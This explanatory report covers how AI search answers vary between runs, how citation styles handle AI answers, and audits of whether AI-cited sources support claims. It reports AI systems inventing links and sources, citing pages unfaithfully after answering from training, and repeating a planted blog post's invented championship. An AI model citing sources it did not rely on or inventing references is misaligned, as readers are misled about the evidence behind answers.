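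Changes were barely more common after 24 hours, when they ranged from 10% to 28%, so new information on the web can't explain most of them. Randomness in the choice of words explains some. When the researchers raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to its usual value of 1, changes after five minutes rose from 9% to 18% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could decide whether to search, and from 15% to 20% for Gemini. But changes were common even at 0, so this randomness can't be the only cause.

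Some of these changes are less stark than the one about Soria. The counts include changes from "yes" to "mixed", and the model that sorted the answers may have labelled two similar paragraphs differently. Some questions also have no settled answer, such as whether K-pop songs now rarely have fully Korean titles. The rates are rough too. AI Overviews have no temperature setting, so the researchers in effect measured them twice under the same conditions, and got 17% and then 11%. ChatGPT and Gemini have moved to newer models since 2025, so their rates may have changed.

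Even so, most changes in wording did not change the verdict. With the temperature at 0, repeated answers had an average Jaccard index for words of between 0.27 and 0.63, yet on every system at least 73% of verdicts stayed the same. Readers see only one answer, however, and cannot tell from it whether the next would reach the same verdict.

Ordinary search results make disagreement easier to see than AI answers do. Kirsten and colleagues labelled the top ten Google results for the same questions, using their titles and short extracts. All ten had the same label for only 16% of questions. For the rest, a reader could see that sources differed or that some were less definite than others. An AI system has to combine its sources into one answer. It can report the disagreement, and 26% of the AI answers did give a mixed verdict, but 55% gave a plain yes and 19% a plain no. If the sources are divided,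 the system may answer yes on one run and no on the next.

### How cited sources change over weeks

The links under an AI answer change even more than its conclusions. Kirsten and colleagues ran the same searches twice, about two months apart, in the summer of 2025. The two sets of links overlapped by 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary Google results. The AI answers still covered largely the same topics, so different pages often led to a similar summary. But the researchers did not measure how much the links changed from one minute to the next, so the 18% reflects both change over two months and ordinary variation between runs.

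In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) separated daily change in cited sources from run-to-run variation. They put 32 questions about subjects such as sports shoes and phone contracts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode over about six weeks. The average overlap between the sources cited from one day to the next, measured by the Jaccard index, was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject. When they repeated the questions up to ten times in quick succession, it was between 0.32 and 0.43. Waiting a day made no clear difference, so nearly all of the apparent daily change was run-to-run variation.

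They read an index of 0.35 as meaning that about 65% of the sources change overnight. But the index counts each replacement twice, so if the two lists are equally long, only about half the sources change.

Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found a similar amount of variation over even shorter periods. Sielinski, who works for a company that measures which websites AI systems cite, collected answers on consumer products once a day for nine days, and on running gear every ten minutes for about four hours. In the daily samples, the median Jaccard index for cited websites was about 0.3 for Gemini, between 0.33 and 0.40 for OpenAI's search product and 0.5 for Perplexity. Sielinski also saved the text of the cited pages and found that most of it had not changed, so edits to the pages can't account for the changing citations.

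Citations also drift over longer periods. Chen and Koudas collected answers every day for 90 days and counted how often the systems cited each page. They then measured how much of the difference in citation counts between pages on the same website persisted from one two-week period to another. Within a single two-week period, between 63% and 67% of the difference was repeatable. Two weeks later, 40% remained for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and 0%. The Perplexity figures are based on few citations, because it cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

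These studies mostly use commercial questions, since companies want to know how often chatbots mention them. Citations in answers about history or medicine might vary less. But if the pattern holds for those subjects, someone who repeats a question to find a source cited last month may not see it again, because the system happened to select different pages or because the pages it usually selects from have changed.

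### Whether search or writing causes the variation

Two large studies seem to disagree about where the variation comes from. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested Reddit Answers, which searches posts on the discussion site Reddit and writes a summary. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each, about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, 42% of pairs of runs found exactly the same posts, and 90% of those pairs had nearly identical text. When the posts differed, only one of 8,657 pairs had nearly identical text. Questions from smaller communities showed the same pattern, though fewer runs found the same posts. The researchers conclude that essentially all the variation comes from retrieval, the step that finds the posts.

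Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that responses citing more of the same websites had only slightly more similar lists. Even when two ChatGPT responses reported the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical lists. Of the three systems, Perplexity cited the most consistent set of websites, but its lists were no more consistent than Gemini's and less consistent than ChatGPT's.

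Part of the explanation is that the two teams had different data. Goyal and colleagues had the list of individual posts that Reddit's server sends with each answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could see only which websites the chatbots showed. One website may have thousands of pages, and a chatbot can read pages that it never cites. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Two answers that show the same websites may therefore draw on quite different pages, which probably accounts for some of the variation that *Ask Again* could not explain.

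The systems also seem to differ in how much randomness they add when they write. Reddit Answers appears to add very little, since the same posts nearly always produced the same text. Chen and Koudas tested the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini by repeatedly asking them to rank several products from fixed facts. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. OpenAI's model scored 0.75, meaning that about seven in eight pairs of products kept the same order. With a web search instead of fixed facts, the score fell to 0.56. Google's model scored 0.89 with fixed facts and 0.76 with a search. So the writing step causes some variation even when the input is the same, and searching adds more.

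Searching sometimes makes answers more consistent than relying on the model's memory. For small software companies that the models had little information about, OpenAI's model scored 0.36 for consistency from memory and 0.59 with a search, which gave it some evidence to rank the companies by.

The measures differ too. Goyal and colleagues compared whole texts using a score for similarity of meaning, which might stay high if the first recommendation swapped places with another. *Ask Again* would count that swap as a different first item. The two results are therefore not interchangeable, and the Reddit figures in particular do not show that ChatGPT would repeat itself if it found the same pages.

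To give two readers the same answer, a provider would have to reproduce the search results, the random draws and the arithmetic, and keep the old model running after each update. Saving the finished answer and showing it again would be much simpler, but it would help only readers who ask the question in the same way.

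## Keeping and citing an AI answer as a record

A chatbot may answer the same question differently next time, so a reader who wants to show a friend an answer has to save it. How much to save depends on what the friend wants to do with the answer.

A friend who is shown a saved AI answer can see what the reader saw from its text and links, but may need the full question and any earlier conversation to understand it. A reply such as "No, two years later" means nothing by itself. The friend also needs the date of the answer and the pages the system retrieved, because those pages can change. Suppose an answer in August says that the Eiffel Tower closes after midnight and links to the tower's website. If the same page gives an earlier time in December, the friend may wrongly conclude that the chatbot misread it. A copy of the page from August would show the original closing time.

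To get the same answer from an AI system again, someone would need the exact model version, the temperature and seed, the original user's location and saved preferences, and the instructions the company adds to every prompt. Ordinary users can't see most of these.

A saved answer shows what the system wrote on one occasion, and getting the same answer again shows that the system will repeat it under the same conditions. Neither shows that the answer is true, so someone who wants to know when a tower closes, for example, has to ask the people who run it.

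### What the citation rules require

The widely used citation rules from the American Psychological Association (APA), the Modern Language Association (MLA) and the editors of *The Chicago Manual of Style* now cover AI answers.

| | APA | MLA | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The company | None | None |
| Prompt | In the writer's own records | Described in the title | In the text or the note |
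| Model | Name of the model or tool | As exact as possible | Version of the tool |
| Date | Day of the chat | Day of the answer | Day of the answer |
| Link | To the specific chat | To the specific chat, if possible | To a public copy of the chat |

Augusta University's *APA 7th Citation Guide* says APA wants readers to be able to "understand, evaluate, and potentially replicate" the work. Yet APA advises writers to leave the prompt out of the reference and keep it themselves. They may also print it in the text or an appendix. Normandale's *APA Citations for Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools* explains that when a writer can't provide a usable link, the reference gives only the company, the year, the name of the tool and its general web address. A reader who follows that address will find an empty chat box instead of the cited answer.

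The MLA revised its rules for citing AI in August 2025, and a college library's *Citation Guides* quotes them at length. The title of an entry describes the prompt, and the writer may shorten it to something like "Theme of nature in Austen's *Mansfield Park*". A reader can then see what the conversation was about but not exactly what the writer asked. The MLA also prefers a stable link to the conversation, but accepts a general link to the tool if no stable link is available.

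For most kinds of writing, Chicago's editors think it is enough to name the tool in the text. For student papers and research articles, The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* suggests a formal note that gives the tool, the company, the date and the link from ChatGPT's Share button. Writers who have edited the AI's text for style or content should say so. According to the library guide *Chicago / Turabian*, the manual also calls for the tool's version, but the editors' sample notes from January 2026 leave it out, so a note that follows them won't show which model wrote the text.

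Under all three sets of rules, a reader can recover the answer while the link works. Once the link fails, the reader has only what the writer chose to quote, and none of the rules requires quoting the whole answer. Writers could solve this by printing the full text in an appendix, which would be easy for a short answer but clumsy for a conversation that went on for days.

APA also exempts writers from citing AI that they use only as a search tool. This makes sense if they read and cite the pages it finds, since writers don't cite library catalogues either. But the paper then has no record of which pages the system offered and which it left out.

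Even the name of the model can be hard to establish. Normandale's librarians tell students who aren't sure of the name to ask the chatbot. The chatbot's answer is weak evidence, because it may be predicted text like any other output. A label in the app or the company's release notes would be better evidence.

*Citing the Uncitable* (Genatowski, 2026) proposes a fuller reference, developed from two online workshops with about ten scholars. The reference lists the prompt, model, platform and date, how the writer preserved the answer (as a transcript, screenshot or exported file), and where a reader can find the copy. This is an improvement because it makes the writer responsible for preserving the answer. But the basic form has no place for the pages the AI retrieved, and an excerpt from the answer is optional. If the archived copy disappears, the reader may have the prompt but no record of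 the answer.

Some librarians would rather students did not cite AI answers at all. *Cite using APA*, a guide from Uppsala University's library, points out that a reference should lead the reader to the original source, and that a chatbot writes a new text each time. The guide makes an exception for writers who want to discuss the AI answer itself. The advice against citing is sensible for an essay on the Eiffel Tower, where the student can cite the tower's operator instead, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice.

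### What a shared link preserves

A shared link is a web address where other people can read a copy of a chat. On a personal ChatGPT account, the copy contains the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Because the user can update the link, two people who follow the same citation on different days could see different texts. Users can also share a single response without the conversation that led to it.

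Google's public links to Gemini chats are more fixed, since the shared page stays the same even if the user later edits or continues the chat. Claude's links also show a snapshot, which the user can update. According to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, these links omit any files the user attached. If someone uploads a contract and asks Claude what it means, a reader of the link will see the interpretation but not the contract.

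Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the company's hidden instructions, the temperature setting or the text of retrieved pages among the contents of a shared chat. The link is therefore a good record of what appeared on the screen, but it doesn't help much with rerunning the chat. It is much better evidence than a screenshot that the chatbot wrote those words, because the page is on the company's own website and anyone can alter a screenshot.

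The user can take that page down at any time by deleting the link or, with ChatGPT, by deleting the conversation or the account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that nobody can restore a deleted chat, and that the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless security or the law requires a longer period. People have good reasons to want this control, because chats often contain health problems, money worries and other people's names. But it also lets a writer remove the evidence for a citation after publication, whereas the author of a printed book cannot recall the copies in libraries.

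Many people can't create a public link to an AI conversation. Only members of the same workspace can open links from ChatGPT's business and education accounts, and the linked page may include messages added later. Anthropic doesn't allow public links on its Team and Enterprise plans. For organisations that use Gemini, public sharing is off until an administrator turns it on, according to Google's *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*. Links from the Minnesota State college system's version of Microsoft Copilot reproduce only the first prompt. These limits protect confidential work, but they also affect students and researchers with institutional accounts, whose teachers and publishers expect a citation.

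### When a company retires the model

The MLA's sample citation is for a September 2024 ChatGPT conversation with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. It removed the GPT-5.1 models in March and GPT-4.5 in June.

Old conversations remain after ChatGPT retires a model, but a newer model answers if the user continues one. Someone who returns to a GPT-4o chat and asks why it gave a certain date will get an explanation from a model that did not write the original answer. The retired models remained available through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send prompts to a model. A researcher could use it to ask GPT-4o the question again, though without the instructions and personal details that ChatGPT adds.

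Companies retire models mainly because keeping them available is expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of doing so rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers set during training, and nobody can run the model without them. The promise means a retired model could be run again, but it doesn't give readers the right to have that done.

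Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and to developers on request, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for its other models.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so keeping it available doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. A library could store the file and run the model decades later, even if the developer had gone bankrupt. If a writer has also saved the prompt, the settings, the software and any retrieved pages, a reader has a realistic chance of getting the same answer. The reader could then confirm that a quoted answer came from the model without trusting the writer. Exact repetition still requires the computer to do the arithmetic in the same order, and the largest models need expensive chips.

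These are strong reasons to choose an open-weight model for a study of how language models behave. They don't help much with an answer somebody has already received from ChatGPT or Gemini, because a different model's reply is no evidence of what the original model wrote.

### Web pages disappear too

A fair comparison for AI answers includes web pages as well as printed books, because writers have cited web pages for decades and those pages often vanish. In *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center tested nearly a million pages that existed at some time between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of them were gone, including 38% of those from 2013. Pew also found at least one dead link in the references of 54% of the Wikipedia articles it sampled. These figures understate the problem for someone checking a citation, because they leave out pages that still load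 but whose text has changed.

Web archives partly solve this problem. The best known, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, stores dated copies of public pages, each at its own address. A reader who finds a dead link can look for a copy from around the date of the citation. The page's publisher cannot quietly rewrite that copy, because another organisation holds it.

An archive can copy a web page without its author's help, but a chat is private until the user shares it. Even then, an archive may never find it, because Anthropic publishes no directory of shared chats, gives each one a long random address and asks search engines not to list them. A writer who wants a lasting record therefore has to create a share link and have an archive copy the chat, or deposit a transcript somewhere public. Anthropic warns users that such outside copies survive after they switch a link off, which puts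 their privacy at risk but lets readers still check the citation.

### Describing a model as bibliographers describe a book

In *Towards a Bibliography for AI Systems*, Ryan Cordell (2023) proposes studying language models much as bibliographers have long studied books whose makers left no account of how they produced them. Bibliographers look at watermarks, the lines that a papermaker's mould leaves in the sheet, and the letters that showed a binder how to order the pages. These marks weren't made for scholars, but they can show how a printer made a book and whether two copies differ.

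Cordell accepts that a model's answer is hard to study this way. A bibliographer can point to a particular copy of an edition, but a model generates a new text for each prompt, and no single place in the machine holds its source. Cordell would therefore describe the whole system that produces the answers, including the training texts, the hardware and the people who rate or filter the model's output. Where companies keep these secret, researchers would look for clues by varying a prompt slightly and collecting the replies, comparing several models, or examining an open model built to imitate a closed one. Cordell calls the result a "speculative" bibliography, a set of hypotheses about what the system is made from.

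In one trial, Cordell looked for traces of training texts by having GPT-4 write a biography of Fanny Fern, a nineteenth-century American author, and counting the four-word sequences it shared with existing biographies. It shared 57 with Wikipedia's article, 27 with Encyclopedia.com's, 24 with one on a women's history site and none with one from Georgetown University. These counts are consistent with GPT-4 having learned about Fern largely from Wikipedia, but they are far from proof, because a long article offers more phrases to match than a short one and websites copy one another. Cordell presents the counts as a proof of concept and aims for probabilities, not certainty, about a model's sources.

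This kind of bibliography can tell a reader what sort of system wrote an answer, but it can't recover an answer that nobody saved. Cordell dealt with that problem by printing the whole biography GPT-4 wrote in an appendix. The talk describes the prompt without quoting it and gives no settings, so a reader couldn't repeat the experiment exactly but can count the phrases again.

Because Cordell kept the text of the biography, anyone can also check its facts. It says that Fern's novel *Ruth Hall* came out in 1856, the year she married James Parton, but the novel came out in 1854. GPT-4 might give the right year if someone asked again, or it might repeat the wrong one every time. A reader can still find the mistake in the saved text by looking up the novel's first edition.

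## How AI answers cite sources and how often the sources support them

To find out whether a saved AI answer is true, a reader has to look at the evidence behind it. Most answers that draw on a web search include links for this purpose, like footnotes in print.

Page numbers let an author cite an exact page of another book, and an index helps readers find passages that nobody has cited for them. In *The Footnote: A Curious History* (1997), Anthony Grafton describes the notes in a modern history book as a second story, beneath the main one, about how the historian found out what happened. A note shows sceptics where to look, so a careless author risks exposure. Grafton doesn't regard notes as proof, though, since historians can misread a source or cite a book they never opened.

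AI systems often write the text first and add references afterward, as historians sometimes do. According to Grafton, Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century German historian famous for archival research, drafted an early book and then searched his notes and extracts for references to attach. A reference added this way can still be accurate, but it doesn't show how the author arrived at the claim.

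### How links get attached

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways developers add citations. In the first, the model writes citations as it goes. The software typically numbers the retrieved passages, prompts the model to put a passage's number after each claim, and turns the numbers into links. The model predicts each number the same way it predicts the words around it, so it can write a 3 without having used passage 3. In the second, the model writes the whole answer first, and software then looks for a passage that matches each sentence.

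Both methods depend on a search that is better at finding texts on the right subject than texts that support the claim. Search software often converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that treatment X reduces symptom Y. The search will bring up papers that mention both, including those that found that X doesn't reduce Y. If the system cites one of these, a reader who only glances at the title will think the paper supports the claim.

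A model can also cite a page for something it learned in training, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents before it writes.) For example, a model can answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany without any documents. If it then cites a page that gives Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the answer didn't depend on the page. If the page only mentions Berlin, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect.

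In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested models on questions based on Wikipedia and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also compared an ordinary model with three search agents that other developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were unfaithful about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. This makes sense because that training gives a model the same reward whether or not it used the page it cites.

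An unfaithful citation can mislead readers when the model's training conflicts with the pages it retrieved. It does no harm to someone who only wants to confirm that Berlin is Germany's capital. But a model trained before the Eiffel Tower got its new antenna might give the old height of 324 metres and cite an old guidebook that agrees, even if its search also found the current figure of 330 on the tower's own site. The reader would see a matching source and no sign of the better one. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT consults far more pages than it cites, so a reader has little chance of noticing what it left out.

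### What makes a citation good

A reader who follows a link cited for the claim that the tower is 330 metres tall can check whether the page exists, is relevant, supports the claim and is reliable. A link to a page that never existed fails the first check. A page about the tower's restaurants exists but is irrelevant. The old guidebook is relevant but doesn't support the claim, because it gives the height as 324 metres. A souvenir shop's page that gives 330 metres supports the claim but is less reliable than the site of the company that runs the tower.

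Most audits concentrate on support. A supported claim is one that the source cited for it states or implies, and researchers count support in two ways. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation, out of all the claims that need one. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. This short answer about the tower makes four claims and has four citations:

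| Claim | Page cited | Does the page support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889 | The tower's own site | Yes |
| The tower opened in 1889 | An encyclopedia | Yes |
| It is 330 metres tall | An old guidebook | No |
| It stands on the Champ de Mars | The tower's own site | Yes |
| It is made of iron | None | There is no page to check |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Deleting the guidebook link would raise precision to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% and the reader would have no more evidence than before. A high precision score therefore means little if the system leaves many claims uncited.

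### Links that don't open

Whether a cited page exists is the easiest thing to test, because a program can request each page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems this way. When a link failed, they searched for the address in the Wayback Machine, where an archived copy would show that the page had once existed. If they found no copy, they concluded that the model had probably invented the address.

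Between 5% and 18% of links failed, depending on the system. Between 3% and 13% of all links also had no archived copy, which suggests that the pages never existed, although some may have been real because the archive doesn't cover the whole web. The deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report, did worst. It gave an average of 113 links per question, and 13% of them had no archived copy, so a typical report had about 15 links to pages that probably never existed. OpenAI's deep research system also had many dead links, but about two-thirds of them had worked at some point, which suggests that they came from an out-of-date search index and were not invented.

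Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program to test links before they finished an answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify some links, mainly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. A smaller OpenAI model received the same warnings but kept proposing links that the program had already rejected.

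All these models are now at least a generation old, but the experiment still shows that companies can easily remove most dead links. Making sure that a linked page supports the claim is much harder.

### Two audits of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues carried out the largest of these audits of Google's AI Overviews. Their 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews, which they split into single claims. A language model compared each claim with the full text of the pages the overview cited, excluding social media and video sites. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support.

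For 7.0% of all claims, none of the retrieved text addressed them. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on the site AXS, which no cited page mentioned. For the other 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted with one another. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, while its source said the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In another case, the sources disagreed about whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024, so one of them supported the overview.

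The 11.0% may be too high. The researchers could not read posts on sites such as Facebook and YouTube, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited them. If those posts supported every such claim, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed between when Google wrote an overview and when the researchers saved its sources. But a claim counted as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, so readers who open only the link next to each claim could find more claims unsupported. Two human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked, so mistakes by the checking model probably had little effect on the rate.

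The New York Times commissioned Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models, to run a different test. The Miami Herald also ran the Times article, under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi entered 4,326 questions into Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The accuracy of the AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

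Multiplying these figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by their links. That share fell from about 54% in October (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% in February (0.91 × 0.44), even though Google's answers had become more accurate. Oumi reports a similar figure for February, 39%.

Google answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the answer's three links led to a Facebook post without a date, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the third to a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A careful reader who opened all three could have become suspicious but would not have found a clear answer. In another case, Google reported no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame. That link was more useful to a reader checking the answer, because the source listed Ma as a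 member.

### Google's objections and the difference between the audits

A Google spokesperson told The New York Times that the Oumi study had "serious holes". Its questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that contains some wrong answers and does not resemble what people usually search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores change by no more than about three percentage points on a corrected version that Google made. This largely answers the complaint about wrong answers but not the one about unusual questions. OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, so mistakes should be more common on the test than in everyday use. The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not test whether ordinary search results would have served people better.

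Google's complaint about errors in the answer key affects the accuracy figures more than the support figures, because whether a page supports a sentence doesn't depend on the key. To measure support, Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links highlighted and the pages' titles and addresses, so a claim could count as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Oumi also used its own AI model as the judge and describes a human check of only 25 accurate overviews.

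The 11% figure is the share of claims that lack support, while Oumi's 56% is the share of answers with at least one such claim. For example, if an answer has seven claims and each independently has an 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all seven are supported is 0.89⁷, or about 44%. The chance that at least one is unsupported is therefore about 56%.

The real data don't follow this pattern. If each overview had 13 independent claims, only about 22% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected would have full support, but 41.9% did, so unsupported claims must be concentrated in some overviews. Oumi's data fit the illustration even less well, because a third of the claims Oumi checked lacked support, not 11%. The two audits' results differ considerably for individual claims, probably because Oumi used harder questions and less of each page. Their results for whole answers are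 much closer, since 58% of the overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit had at least one unsupported claim.

### Medical answers

Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support for statements in AI Overviews on health. They used a public version of Oumi's checking model to compare the statements with the pages cited for them. After correcting for the model's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which did not appear in any of the cited pages.

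The researchers could check 12,175 cited statements, but another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If 56.7% of the cited statements were supported, then about 40% of all the statements in the two groups were. The second figure is closer to recall and more useful to someone checking a whole answer. Of the overviews on high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do the most harm, 17.6% had no citations, compared with 6.4% of those on low-risk questions.

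Xu and colleagues found a higher rate of support for claims about health, 94.8%, which was the highest of any subject they studied. But that figure comes from only 74 overviews, which appeared for trending searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used long questions written to resemble conversations with a medical chatbot. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page in the overview. Some of the gap comes from the model Agnoli and colleagues used to check statements, which was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, the model found support for 54%, while human coders found support for 67%.

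The researchers also graded each overview against a checklist that physicians had written for that question, and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported its statements. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others, so the presence of links under a medical answer is a poor guide to whether the advice is right. The cited pages may be out of date or incomplete, or Gemini may write medical answers mainly from its training and the system may add links afterwards, as in the Berlin example. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

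### Research agents

A research agent is an AI system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as agents on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. The cited pages supported the claims less often, from 39% of claims for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who checked only that a link opened and was on the right subject would therefore miss most of the problems.

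More searching made support worse. The researchers limited two models to different numbers of tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions, and measured the share of claims with support:

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They suggest that models mix up facts when combining many sources. Their scoring was strict, however. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if it may have belonged only to the last one, and they counted uncertain cases as failures. These rules may make the percentages too low, but they were the same at every depth, so they can't easily explain the decline. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are out of date.

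Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where mistakes come from in three open-source systems. Each system divides the work among several agents, which run on different language models in two systems and on the same one in the third. Some agents search the web and extract passages, others turn the passages into notes, and a coordinator writes the final report. A fact can lose its citation or change meaning each time one agent passes it to the next.

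Citation recall was 59% in the best of the three systems, 29% in another and 7% in the third, which ran on a much smaller model. In the best system, only 4% of passages copied from a single page were faulty, but 71% of the sentences in the notes had a mistake. The coordinator introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. Most of these were missing or incomplete citations for information it had received, and about 30% were claims its input didn't support. These shares are approximate because the researchers classified the errors with a language model, which matched human judgement on 76% of 50 sentences.

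They then tried two small changes to the best system. One gave the coordinator the original passages instead of the notes, and the other told the coordinator not to use information without a citation. On a larger set of questions, each change raised recall from about 65% to 70%. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the original passages and to 91% with the instruction. These gains are useful, but about three claims in ten still lacked support.

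### News answers in 2025

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025) is the largest study of AI answers about news. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, carried it out with the BBC. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The companies have since replaced the models that were tested.

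The EBU's press release (2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. The 31% covers missing and misleading attributions as well as sources that don't support a claim, and it is a share of answers, not claims, so it isn't comparable with the 11% of claims in Google's overviews.

Gemini accounted for much of the total. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. Sourcing therefore depended heavily on how a company built its product. The assistants were also improving. For questions about BBC coverage, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study published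 in February 2025 to 37%.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) gives examples of citations that did not support the answer. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the European Union's "Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor an official policy of that name existed. Gemini listed "fentanyl-related items" among the goods covered by US tariffs, but the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to stop the fentanyl trade. Asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died, although the source it cited correctly named Leo XIV. The answer matched what a model would have learned before Francis's death, so ChatGPT may have relied on its training instead of the source.

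### Whether the cited source is reliable

A page can support a claim and still be a bad source. In the same set of examples, Copilot said NATO had 30 members and cited a real 2023 story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. The story was accurate when CBC published it, but NATO had 32 members by the time somebody asked.

Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews choose better sources than ordinary Google results. Xu and colleagues rated websites with a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the scored links on the first page of results. Much of the difference comes from social media and other sites where anyone can post, which supplied 14% of the overviews' links and half of the first page's. But the first three ordinary results, which are all that many people look at, scored slightly higher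 than the overviews' sources. The score covers only about 60% of the pages that overviews cited.

On health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five ordinary results were slightly better than the overviews' sources. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on government services and academic hospitals. A program scored the pages, and those cited by the overviews did slightly worse on four of six measures, including whether they named a qualified author or came from a recognised institution. Although the two studies seem to conflict, both suggest that overviews offer no clear improvement over the links at the top of the page.

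Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely unrelated to how well they supported its claims. A model can misreport an excellent newspaper or accurately summarise a worthless page, so better sources would not necessarily lead to better support.

Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, demonstrated the second possibility with a blog post about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. The post described an invented championship in South Dakota and put Germain first. A day later, Google's answer to a search on the subject also put him first and cited the championship. The blog post existed, was relevant and fully supported the answer, so an audit that measured only support would have counted the citation as correct. Google told The New York Times that most such examples come from searches people wouldn't actually make, and that its systems block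 the overwhelming majority of spam.

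## Whether readers check the sources

A citation can protect readers who never follow it. Suppose an encyclopedia says that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 and cites a history of Paris that gives 1889. If 500 people own the encyclopedia and each has a 1% chance of looking up the history, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. That reader can report the mistake to the publisher or in a review, and the correction will apply to the other 499 copies because they contain the same wrong date.

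The protection fails if nobody checks the sources, or if the person who checks doesn't report the errors. *SemanticCite* (2025) cites an analysis of prestigious science journals that found substantive errors in about 25% of citations, such as crediting a paper with a claim it doesn't make. Every subscriber had the same text, yet the errors were still there when researchers looked for them.

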